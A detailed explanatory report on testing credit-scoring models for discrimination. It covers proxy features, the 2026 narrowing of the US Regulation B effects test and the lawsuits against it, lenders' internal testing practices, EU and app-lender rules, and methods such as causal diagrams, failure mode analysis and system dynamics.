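Someone has to choose which groups to test. BISG uses six broad categories, so a lender could treat Asian applicants well on average while refusing most Hmong applicants. But dividing people more finely makes some groups very small. Six racial groups, two sexes and two age bands make 24 combinations. If a lender compared each combination with the average at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if it treated everyone fairly. Changing the model to help one group may also hurt another.

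Someone also has to decide which correlations are acceptable. Sharma suggests that lenders guide their choice of B by how strongly features they already accept, such as credit scores, reveal membership in each group. That would make decisions more consistent, but it would also carry forward past judgments, including any bad ones. Setting B cannot settle whether a lender should use income despite its link with race, because that depends on how one weighs accurate pricing against unequal access to credit.

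Lenders can often infer sex from first names, but they have no comparable method for disability. They can sometimes infer religion from names too. Chasalow and colleagues accurately estimated the religious sects of Lebanese voters by replacing the census table with lists of typical names, some of them generated by a language model. A similar method might identify many American Sikhs, but it would be of little use for distinguishing Baptists from Methodists, who share many of the same names.

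*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes training methods that don't need group labels. They improve the model's results for whichever people it serves worst. But these people may have nothing in common except that the model was wrong about them. In lending, they could be borrowers who looked safe but defaulted after a car accident. A model that adapted to them would become more sensitive to unusual cases without necessarily helping disabled applicants.

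Where the law allows it, an independent organization could ask a sample of applicants about disability or religion and keep the answers from the lender. Suppose 2,000 applicants respond, 200 of them are disabled, and the lender approves about 60% of applicants overall. A gap of less than about seven percentage points between the approval rates of disabled and other applicants could easily be due to chance. The survey would also miss people who didn't want to disclose a disability and people who never applied.

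## What does the law require, and what do lenders do in practice?

Since July 21, 2026, the main US federal rule on credit discrimination has covered proxies only if a lender uses them on purpose. Other laws still let borrowers challenge an accidental proxy in a mortgage model and, in many states, in models for other loans. But people who test lending models at US financial institutions told researchers that they did so mainly because federal examiners checked, so the change may weaken testing even though these other laws remain. In the European Union, where discrimination law doesn't depend on intent, the main new duties for credit scoring start in December 2027. Few app lenders in poorer countries seem to test their models for fairness.

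### What the federal rule now covers

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. From 1977, Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under the Act, included an "effects test" that made lenders liable for disparate impact even if they didn't intend to discriminate. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group was unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet with a less discriminatory alternative.

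The CFPB removed this test in April 2026 and added a sentence to Regulation B stating that the Act doesn't provide for it. Under the new official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), using a neutral feature is illegal only if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Under this rule, a lender can therefore use a nearly perfect proxy for ethnicity as long as it doesn't intend to advantage or disadvantage people because of their ethnicity.

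The earlier example of a grocery chain whose customers mostly belong to an ethnic group, G, shows how much intent matters. The entries below follow the most natural reading of the old and new texts, but no court has yet applied the new text to a case like this.

| What the lender did | Old effects test | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chose the grocery feature in order to refuse members of G | Unlawful | Unlawful |
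| Software selected the feature, and nobody noticed that it stood in for G | Unlawful if the lender had no business need for it or had a less discriminatory alternative | Probably lawful |
| Staff found out from a test and kept the feature because it improved predictions | Same as above | Unclear |
| The lender used income, which also lowered G's approvals | Probably lawful if income predicted default and no good alternative existed | Lawful |

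The third case is hard because a lender can know that a feature harms a group without intending the harm. A jury might infer intent from a memo in which staff discussed the feature's link with ethnicity, or it might accept that the staff cared only about defaults. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical gaps alone can't prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left the question to the courts.

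Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to test their models. The CFPB declined that request too, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A lender that finds a proxy and removes it has a good answer to any accusation of intent, although a cautious lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to test, because a test may produce evidence that the lender knew about a proxy.

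Parts of the old rule survive. Lenders still can't use any protected characteristic except age as an input to a credit score, and they can't count old age against an applicant. They must still tell applicants why they were refused. The commentary still describes scoring systems as generally treating all applicants objectively, and so avoiding disparate treatment. That reasonably describes any system that applies the same formula to everyone, including the grocery lender's.

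The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that ordinary standards shut out. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs. So if a for-profit lender discovers that its model has been refusing reliable members of G, it can't respond with a program reserved for them.

### Does the Act itself cover disparate impact?

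The CFPB argues that it had no choice, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered disparate impact. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it does. In the closest precedent, the 2015 case *Inclusive Communities*, the Court looked for words in the Fair Housing Act about the results of an action as well as its motives, and found them in a ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race and the other protected characteristics.

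The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B, had relied on a 1975 House committee report and a 1976 Senate committee report to support the effects test. The Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited *Griggs*, the employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims. The CFPB accepts that these reports are evidence for the effects test but gives more weight to the statute's wording. Some of its supporters add that both reports came after Congress wrote the ban on credit discrimination in 1974.

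Opponents have a good reply in another part of the Fair Housing Act, Section 805, which bans discrimination in home loans and, like the credit law, does not mention results. The Supreme Court still held in *Inclusive Communities* that Section 805 covers disparate impact. If "discriminate" can include unintended effects in a mortgage, it is hard to see why it can't in a car loan from the same bank.

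The CFPB answers that section 805 exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. An appraiser who lowers a valuation because the local schools are bad isn't acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the law already covered unintended effects. The credit law has no such exemption. This is a real difference, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed section 805, so the exemption is better evidence of what a later Congress assumed than of what the original words meant.

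Another argument is that courts setting punitive damages under the credit law must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replies that the phrase could refer to degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. A simpler reply is that the law also requires lenders to send notices of refusal, which a lender can easily fail to do by accident, so the phrase would make sense even if every act of discrimination had to be intentional.

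Precedent favors the opponents, though less strongly than they suggest. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The two courts that found coverage discussed the statute's wording only briefly, and the Supreme Court vacated one of their decisions on other grounds. By contrast, all nine appeals courts that had considered the Fair Housing Act by the time Congress amended it agreed that it covered disparate impact. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the credit law to intentional discrimination, but the CFPB is right that a failure to pass a bill is weak evidence of what an earlier law means.

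The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear disparate impact claims will consider race when designing their policies, or will drop new products that could widen access to credit. It suspects that balancing outcomes by race would violate the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Critics answer that the CFPB gave no example of a lender doing this, and that a lender, unlike a college with limited places, doesn't have to reject one applicant to accept another.

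The critics' most important practical point is that intent is very hard to prove when software chooses the features. A machine-learning model has no motives, and the people who trained it may never have looked at the feature that caused the harm. The CFPB responds that lenders who use neutral features as a pretext will remain liable, and that Congress chose to leave any remaining gap. The federal rule therefore doesn't cover accidental proxies, which are probably the most common kind in alternative data.

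The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as it had proposed it.

### The two lawsuits

Four organizations sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, before the rule took effect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) lists them as the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI. The first two are nonprofits. BLDS sells statistical analysis to lenders and SolasAI sells software. Both companies work on fair lending, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in the effects test. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers and skipped required procedures, and that the appointment of its acting director was invalid.

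The civil rights group National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they are challenging the end of disparate impact liability, the limits on special purpose programs, and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing. The first suit doesn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the rule remains in force.

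A victory for the plaintiffs might not settle what the Act means. A judge could strike down the rule because the CFPB allowed too little time for comments or analyzed the costs badly, without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB could then try again. While the rule is in force, a borrower can also sue a lender under the Act and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's reading. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency.

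However, the Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Lenders may therefore be safe from federal claims over the effects of loans they make now, regardless of how the lawsuits end.

### Which loans other laws still cover

The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, loans that use a home as collateral and loans to improve a home, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The Act therefore couldn't help Ruth, the home health aide who wants $2,000 to repair her car, if a lender refused her because of an accidental proxy for her race. It would apply if she wanted the money to repair her roof. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) is a nonprofit that represents the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, so it isn't neutral in the dispute.

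In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its regulation on disparate impact. Repeal wouldn't undo the *Inclusive Communities* ruling, so borrowers could still sue. But the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover age. An accidental proxy for age, such as graduation year, could therefore escape both federal laws even in a mortgage model.

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the remaining protection comes mostly from the states. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws cover disparate impact. The NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York strong. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest shows that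 a state can act without federal help. State courts don't have to follow the CFPB's reading of the federal law when they interpret their own state's laws.

The same model can therefore carry more legal risk in one state than in another. A personal lender could keep the grocery feature in a state where the law requires proof of intent, but might have to justify it in Massachusetts. A national lender may find it cheaper to meet the stricter standard everywhere, an incentive that doesn't apply to lenders operating only in states with weak laws.

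Other federal agencies have also stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the FTC had done so. State officials or private plaintiffs will probably bring any future claims, but a refused applicant seldom has the data to show how a model treated other people.

### How US lenders test their models

Most of what the public knows about lenders' testing comes from *The Fair Lending Model*, which is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. The researchers approached more than 100 people and promised to protect their identities. They reached nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and participants may have made their work sound better than it was. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rule.

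Every participant from a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance with them. A typical review begins by ranking models by risk, so a model that sets interest rates gets a closer look than one that never affects a customer directly. Reviewers then go through the features. A former regulator described color-coded lists in which lenders ban red features, analyze yellow ones further, and allow green ones because they have a clear and defensible connection with credit.

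A color list can miss a proxy that combines several features, because each feature could be rated green on its own. Lenders therefore also test their riskiest models for differences in results between groups, using measures such as the adverse impact ratio, and look for an alternative model if the gap is large. Most still search by drop-one analysis, though some of them consider it outdated.

Lenders' tests differ so much that one lender could pass a model another would reject. At one institution, staff compare the model's predictions for each group with that group's past default rate, and treat the model as low risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. The grocery model would pass this test even though it refuses 60% of G, because it underestimates the group's average risk.

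Some models get no statistical test. A lawyer at another institution said the institution often skipped the test when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because staff weren't sure what they would change if they found a gap. This is risky because ordinary credit features can combine to reveal a person's group. Lenders also test mainly for race and sex. One engineer reported that firms had little interest in testing for other protected characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied without such tests.

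### Why the builders can't see the results

Many lenders separate the people who build a model from the people who test it for bias, and only the testers may see estimates of applicants' race and sex. Lenders do this to prevent disparate treatment, since a modeler who has no data on race can't put it into a model.

This arrangement also keeps modelers from fixing the problems that testers find. One engineer described modelers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis that explained why. They made a change, sent the model back and waited to learn whether they had guessed correctly. This might take a few rounds for a model with ten features, but it could take months for one with hundreds of features that interact. Another engineer cited the separation as one reason for leaving a job.

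As a compromise, one lender has tried giving its modelers an automatic tool that estimates how biased a model is without showing them anyone's race or ethnicity. The lender limits how often they may run it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could work out which features tracked race. At other lenders, a single team first builds the most accurate model it can, and only then measures the gaps between groups.

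The separation makes most sense if the main danger is that modelers would misuse data on race. With alternative data, the bigger danger is usually that modelers don't realize what a feature reveals, and hiding the test results from them makes that mistake harder to correct.

### Who decides whether to change the model

A fair lending team can recommend a less discriminatory model, but business executives usually decide whether to use it. An engineer said an executive has the right to decide that the alternative isn't worth its cost and to accept the legal risk of keeping the original. A lawyer said lenders aren't expected to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a gap between groups. The law required lenders to justify gaps and to consider alternatives that served their purpose about as well, but it never required them to eliminate every gap.

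The meaning of "about as well" was a constant source of conflict. Some lenders refused to accept any loss of accuracy, as Upstart did in its dispute with its monitor. One vendor recalled modelers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 2.5% fall is 0.02, which is 20,000 times the change those modelers called meaningful.

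The comparison is a little unfair to the modelers, because retraining costs money and a lender may sensibly tolerate a temporary decline that it wouldn't accept permanently in a new model. Still, it shows that lenders don't regard losses of this size as a threat to their business. Safety therefore can't justify a refusal to give up a millionth of a point, and profit hardly can either.

When a lender keeps a model despite a gap, its staff often write a memo justifying the decision to regulators. The memo lists the features, the test results, any alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Several participants felt that producing this record had become the real purpose of the search for alternatives. Others used the lack of precise rules to do more than the minimum. One firm tried as many combinations of features and settings as its budget allowed, and its lawyers accepted the method because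 the firm used demographic data only to compare models after training.

### What happens if examiners stop asking?

Participants said they did this work out of fear of examinations more than lawsuits. Financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender's models even when no one suspects discrimination, whereas the federal agency that enforces employment law mostly waits for complaints. A lawyer whose institution was constantly examined said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." A vendor who had also worked in insurance, where regular bias testing wasn't expected, hadn't seen insurers do it voluntarily.

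This is the best available evidence on how lenders may respond to the new rule, and it isn't encouraging. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would barely change their compliance programs, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims. That may be true of banks with large mortgage businesses, but it is less plausible for companies that make only personal loans, since the people interviewed had worried much less about private lawsuits than about examiners. Also, a state attorney general can investigate only a few lenders at a time.

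Lenders still have some reasons to test. They may want to find good borrowers whom their models have missed, or expect a future administration to restore the effects test. Staff may also care about the results. Fair lending teams persuaded colleagues partly by asking whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing. But several participants had needed the threat of enforcement to win these arguments, and their opponents now have the better legal case.

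### The European Union

EU equality law bans "indirect discrimination" by race and sex in services such as credit, unless the provider can justify the practice. Indirect discrimination is roughly equivalent to disparate impact and doesn't require proof of intent. EU directives don't extend this protection to age or religion in lending, though some member states do.

The AI Act, a separate law from 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to examine their training data for bias and allow for human oversight. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

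Before using such a system, a lender will also have to carry out an impact assessment. It must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the lender will do if the harm occurs. The lender must then report the results to a regulator. If the lender scores phone records, a serious assessment would have to consider how this affects women who borrow a relative's phone, which a search for proxies can easily miss. The Act's preamble suggests that lenders could consult representatives of the affected groups, but they don't have to. The Act also doesn't set a maximum gap in approval rates between groups, so a lender could document a harm and still use the system.

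The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, limits the data lenders can use. They must judge applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They can't use data from social networks, such as what applicants write on Facebook, or data on health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation.

It is unclear how much of the data in a bank statement this rule covers. In 2022 the EU's highest court held, in a case about public officials' declarations, that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data. If courts apply the same reasoning to credit, a feature based on donations to a mosque would be unlawful however well it predicted default. A weak proxy, such as phone brand, would be harder to exclude on this ground, but a lender would still have to explain why it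 was relevant financial information. The directive's list of sensitive data doesn't include sex or age.

The European approach therefore has an advantage in regulating alternative data, because it excludes some of the most revealing sources before anyone has to prove harm. But it may also deprive lenders of information that would have helped people without credit files.

### Kenya, India and the app lenders

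Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires a lender to tell a customer when software alone has made a decision that significantly affects her, and she can ask the lender to reconsider. This could help a woman whose score reflects her husband's calls, if she learns why she was refused. India's central bank requires digital lenders to record a borrower's age, occupation and income before they lend, so that the assessment can be audited. Neither rule requires a lender to compare its results for men and women.

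Few app lenders in poorer countries appear to make that comparison voluntarily. Between August 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer spoke about fairness with 25 executives, data scientists, investors and researchers connected with such lenders. Most of the companies used machine learning to score smartphone data. The interviewer had invited more than 160 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Sixty percent of the interviewees were based in the United States, and only one was in Kenya.

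Most of the lenders either hadn't considered how to make their models fair or believed that a model was fair if it didn't know the applicant's gender. One said it didn't consider fairness because it didn't bring bias into the model. This approach, fairness through unawareness, can't help a woman whose phone records describe someone else.

Other interviewees pointed to the good their companies did. They considered an app that lends to day laborers whom banks ignore fair because any loan was better than none. One founder considered his app fair because anybody could download it, but people without smartphones can't, and in Kenya and India more of them are women than men. Nobody argued for equal approval rates, and several thought it wasn't a lender's job to correct social inequality. One chief executive reasoned that if women in his markets had less money on average, lower scores for them could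 be accurate. This is the income problem again, and he has a point about repayment, but a company can't know whether its scores for women are accurate until it compares them with what women repay.

Only one interviewee described a specific measure of fairness, and her company was also the only one with an ethics committee. The company compares its earnings, after losses, across risk segments and considers it unfair to earn more from a segment than its risk warrants. This resembles the profit test that auditors applied to the US personal lender, and like that test it covers only people who got loans. It can also miss a gap between men and women within a segment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women in the same segment pay the same rate, and 12 of the men and six of the women default. If the company prices the loans correctly for the segment's 9% default rate, the women pay for some of the men's risk.

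Part of the explanation was that many of the companies were unprofitable start-ups, and that investment in financial technology had fallen by 42% in 2023. A researcher at an organization that funds such lenders said the lenders felt bound by growth targets they had agreed with investors and would need more resources to check for fairness.

Several of these companies, however, lend to some people at random when they enter a new market, to learn who repays. That gives them repayment records for people a model would have refused, which most US lenders don't have. If they also asked those borrowers for their gender and whether they shared a phone, and kept the answers out of the model, they could find out whose scores were wrong.

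## How can knowledge of borrowers' lives expose failures before launch?

A lender can find out whose scores were wrong by lending to some people at random, but only after some of them have defaulted. People who know how borrowers live can point out some of the errors earlier, because they know why a value turns up in the data. They may also think of harms that no proxy test measures, such as a refusal notice that reveals to a violent husband that his wife has been sleeping elsewhere. But they don't think of everything, so a lender still has to test its model. In two hospital studies, the closest evidence available, expert teams failed to list the kinds of failure behind 34% and 41% of reported incidents.

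Bank records may show that an applicant's wages stop in November, and somebody who knows her trade can explain that she picks fruit and that this happens every year. The same value can also mean different things for different people. A falling balance may be a bad sign for a clerk, while a shopkeeper's balance falls whenever she buys stock. People also change their behavior once they know what a lender counts, for example by moving money back and forth between two accounts to look busier.

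Borrowers know their own circumstances best, but other people see patterns across many borrowers' lives. Credit counselors may know which bills people stop paying first. A housing historian can explain why two families with the same income often have different savings. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration mostly refused to insure mortgages in Black neighborhoods, so fewer Black families had a home to borrow against or pass on. This is one reason some applicants have no relatives who could help them in a bad month.

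Loan officers meet applicants, so they can compare each score with what they know about the person. *Fairness in algorithmic decision systems* (Koefer, Lemken and Pauls, 2023) describes Qredits, a Dutch nonprofit that lends to very small businesses. When it introduced a risk score in 2017, loan officers noticed scores that seemed too high or too low and asked the data analysts to explain or adjust them. These checks were informal and began only once the score was in use. Scores of 7 or more out of 10 could also let an applicant skip the usual visit, so officers had less chance to notice a score that was too high. The analysts believed that the model couldn't discriminate because it used only "objective variables" and left out gender and country of origin. The evidence comes from company documents and one interview with two analysts, so it can't show how many errors the officers caught.

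Much of this knowledge is never written down. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a bank that legitimately uses nationality to score new customers for the risk of money laundering. If the bank then feeds that score into its credit model, it has created a proxy for national origin from its own data. A compliance officer might know that the score uses nationality, but the credit team sees only a column called "risk".

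### Drawing the causes of a feature

Causal diagrams are one way to record such knowledge. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, so people can point to the arrow they disagree with. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew early versions around 1920 to study inheritance in guinea pigs, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the modern rules for reading them in the 1990s.

Suppose a phone company wants to lend to its subscribers and invents a feature called night-time regularity, the share of the past 90 nights that a phone spent connected to its most-used tower. The company thinks people with a stable home are more likely to repay. If Ruth, the home health aide, slept at a client's house three nights a week, her regularity would be about 57%.

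The company asks a credit counselor, a farm employer, a worker from a women's refuge and one of its own network engineers why a phone might move around at night.

| Reason for irregular nights | Could the reason itself lead to default? | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a home and staying with friends | Yes, because it often follows money trouble | Race or ethnicity, through differences in savings |
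| Seasonal work | Only if the year's income falls short | National origin |
| Caring for a sick parent | Perhaps, if it reduces paid work | Sex or age |
| Leaving a violent partner | Perhaps, if moving is expensive or the partner ran up debts | Sex |
| Living halfway between two towers | No | Nothing about the person |

In the diagram, an arrow runs from each reason to irregular nights, and some of the reasons also have an arrow to default. No arrow runs from irregular nights to default, because where a borrower's phone is at night doesn't cause her to miss a payment. Irregular nights can predict default only as a proxy for the reasons that cause it, so the company would do better to measure those reasons directly.

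Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have irregular nights. Of these, 40 have lost a stable home and have a 20% risk of default. The other 60 move around for other reasons and have a 5% risk, like the 900 applicants with regular nights. The average risk among the 100 is 11%, so a lender with a 10% cut-off refuses them all, including 60 who are as safe as everyone it approves. This feature could easily pass a proxy test, because seasonal workers, caregivers and women who have left violent partners needn't share any one protected characteristic.

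The refuge worker might also notice that if a woman leaves a home where she slept every night and moves to one new address, her score is at its worst about six weeks later, when she may need to borrow a deposit for an apartment. This is because her regularity falls to 50% after 45 nights and then recovers.

### Rating the ways it could fail

A causal diagram explains what a feature means, but not how much harm a mistake would do, which failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) assesses. The US military issued a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and hospitals adopted it in the 1990s after its wide use in aerospace and car manufacturing. As Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a team with varied expertise maps a process and lists what could go wrong at each step, with causes and effects. It then rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty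 of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings to decide what to fix first.

For the phone company, the process runs from the tower's record of a phone to the notice explaining why an applicant was refused. The ratings below are illustrative, and a real team would have to debate them.

| Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
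| Caregivers pay for risk they don't pose | 5 | 7 | 8 | 280 |
| A woman who has left a violent partner can't borrow a deposit | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Seasonal workers are refused despite enough yearly income | 6 | 8 | 5 | 240 |
| A violent partner reads the refusal notice and learns that she sleeps elsewhere | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
| A home between two towers looks like two homes | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |

The worst harm ranks fourth out of five. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a similar result at an English cancer center. Treating the wrong patient got the maximum severity rating, but the product of its ratings ranked 31st of 36 because the error was unlikely and easy to detect.

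Multiplication also treats the ratings as amounts when they are only rankings. As Shebl and colleagues point out, a rating of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. One extra point of severity would add 56 to the product for caregivers but only 27 to the product for the woman who needs a deposit. The ratings can also be unreliable. When staff at the cancer center first rated 34 failure modes separately, their ratings for half of the modes differed by more than five points on at least one scale.

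Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest subtracting one from each rating and writing the results side by side as a three-digit code. The refusal notice becomes 918 and the caregivers' overpayment 467, so the notice moves to the top. Sorting by this code ranks severity first, so a very rare disaster will always outrank a common and fairly serious harm. A team with a short list can avoid both problems by discussing every line.

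The exercise should produce a test, a change to the design and a condition for not launching.

Among past borrowers with irregular nights, the company compares those who paid rent steadily with those who had stopped paying. If the diagram is right, the steady payers should default about as often as people who sleep at home. The company needs a large enough sample, because three defaults among 60 borrowers would fit a true default rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Thirty defaults among 600 would narrow the range to about 3% to 7%.

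If the first group repays as well as everyone else, the company replaces night-time regularity with rent payments and treats a missing rent record as neutral. This should help most seasonal workers and caregivers. The change could still hurt a woman who stopped paying rent on the home she fled, so staff need to be able to disregard those missed payments.

The company doesn't launch any score that uses night-time location if someone other than the applicant could see the reason for a refusal. US lenders have to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so the company can't solve this by leaving location out of the notice. It also doesn't launch a score if the model overestimates the default rate of seasonal workers or caregivers by more than two percentage points. The exact limit is a judgment, but it gives people something to check, which a rule to "treat applicants fairly" would not.

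### Refusals that make the next refusal likelier

The usual causal diagram has no loops, so it can't show how a lending decision changes the data used for later ones. If the phone company refuses a caregiver a loan, she gains no repayment record. When she applies again, her file is still thin, so the model has little data about her except where she sleeps. By then, an equally safe applicant who got the first loan has a year of payments on her record.

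System dynamics is a method for mapping such loops. The engineer Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s after working on control systems and aircraft simulators. He showed that puzzling swings in companies' orders and inventories arose because managers ignored the effects of their own decisions. Critics said his later model of cities built in his team's assumptions and left out those of residents. Practitioners responded by developing ways to build models with the people affected.

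Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, apply the method to lending. In their diagram, payments raise credit scores, higher scores bring more loans, and more loans allow more payments. This is a reinforcing loop, which can also run downward. Defaults create a balancing loop, because they lower scores and so reduce further borrowing. To simulate the system, the modeler turns the diagram into quantities that rise and fall:

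borrowers next year = borrowers now + new loans − loans repaid − defaults

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers with four-year loans, and 80% of them will eventually repay. About 200 finish repaying each year (1,000 × 0.8 / 4) and about 50 default (1,000 × 0.2 / 4). With 300 new loans, the lender ends the year with 1,050 borrowers.

Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending to two groups that both started with an average credit score of 550. Members of one group had an 80% chance of paying off a loan, compared with 60% in the other. In year 10, the lender either halved the credit score it required or gave people with low scores longer to repay. Both policies earned almost the same profit. The gap between the groups' scores widened after the lender lowered its requirement. With longer loans, both groups' scores improved, and the group less likely to repay improved more.

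The simulation doesn't show that the lower requirement did harm, because the gap would have widened by almost exactly as much if the lender had changed nothing. Longer loans also delayed defaults without preventing them, since the chance of repaying never changed. In the example above, eight-year loans would halve the number of defaults each year, but 20% of borrowers would still default in the end. Borrowers would probably also pay more interest.

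The simulation is more useful for exposing assumptions. Martin and colleagues themselves ask whether credit scores are the right thing to improve, or whether borrowers' financial well-being matters more. They also advise modelers to include causes they have no data on, because leaving a cause out amounts to assuming it has no effect. For the phone company, that would mean estimating how many refused caregivers never apply again, and checking whether the simulation's result changes much across plausible guesses.

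### Plausible stories and easily changed data

The phone company reasoned that people who sleep in one place are settled, and that settled people pay their debts. A committee might have approved the feature because this story sounds reasonable. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, argue that US oversight of credit has relied too much on such stories. Regulators and industry experts have asked for a "sufficient", "logical", "close" or "significant" link between data and creditworthiness without making clear what would count as one.

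Machine learning makes this worse because it can find correlations that people explain only afterward. If drinking coffee at breakfast predicted repayment, somebody would suggest that coffee drinkers are more alert. Kesari and Verstraete conclude that intuition can help people frame questions about fairness, but only testing can establish whether a feature does what a lender claims.

Even when a factor does predict default, borrowers' stories still matter in deciding whether it is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to keep medical debt out of credit reports, but a federal court struck it down that July. Kesari and Verstraete think that medical debt probably does predict default, though the CFPB had disputed this. They think the rule rested mainly on the belief that no one should be refused a loan because of an illness. Testing accuracy can't settle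 whether that belief is right, or whether leaving a violent partner should count against a borrower.

Kesari and Verstraete's other concern is gaming, which means changing the data without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, someone whose insurer rewards walking can strap the step counter to a dog. People are most likely to game features that are easy to change, such as their web browser, and least likely to earn a degree to improve a score. Night-time regularity would be very easy to change, because anyone who knew that lenders scored it could leave their phone at home. Kesari and Verstraete want lenders to audit regularly how easily people can game the data. They also cite research suggesting that gaming is rarer than people fear, so a lender should measure it before designing around it.

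Kesari and Verstraete see one advantage in features that nobody would guess, since these are harder to game. But an applicant who can't guess what counts also can't correct a mistake. If a caregiver left her phone at home while she slept at her mother's, she would be altering the record, but her score would become more accurate. Kesari and Verstraete emphasize harm, and by that standard the gaming that should worry a lender is the kind that gets people loans they can't repay.

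The case for testing is persuasive, but a new lender has no repayment records of its own to test. It also has to know which groups to look for. A phone company's data doesn't record who is a caregiver, and the company would have no reason to collect that information until somebody explained why caregivers sleep in two places.

### How many failures do experts foresee?

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses a well-known failure in health care, in which an algorithm that picked out US patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its designers used past health spending to measure need, which seemed sensible because sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so they spent less when they were equally ill. Martin and colleagues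 think Black patients could probably have prevented this by helping to define the problem, which is plausible but untested.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of predicted and actual failures for a credit model, but hospitals have made such comparisons. In Shebl and colleagues' study, two teams analyzed how their hospitals used two antibiotics and listed possible failures. Their lists covered 13 of the 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, a problem their own colleagues had already reported repeatedly.

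At the cancer center, seven staff spent a total of about 30 hours on the analysis, and their list covered 25 of 38 reported incidents. Most of the incidents it missed were delays or problems with appointments. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that the discussion had focused on wrong actions and neglected failures to act. A lender's team could easily make the same mistake by listing wrong refusals and forgetting people who never apply because they don't have a smartphone.

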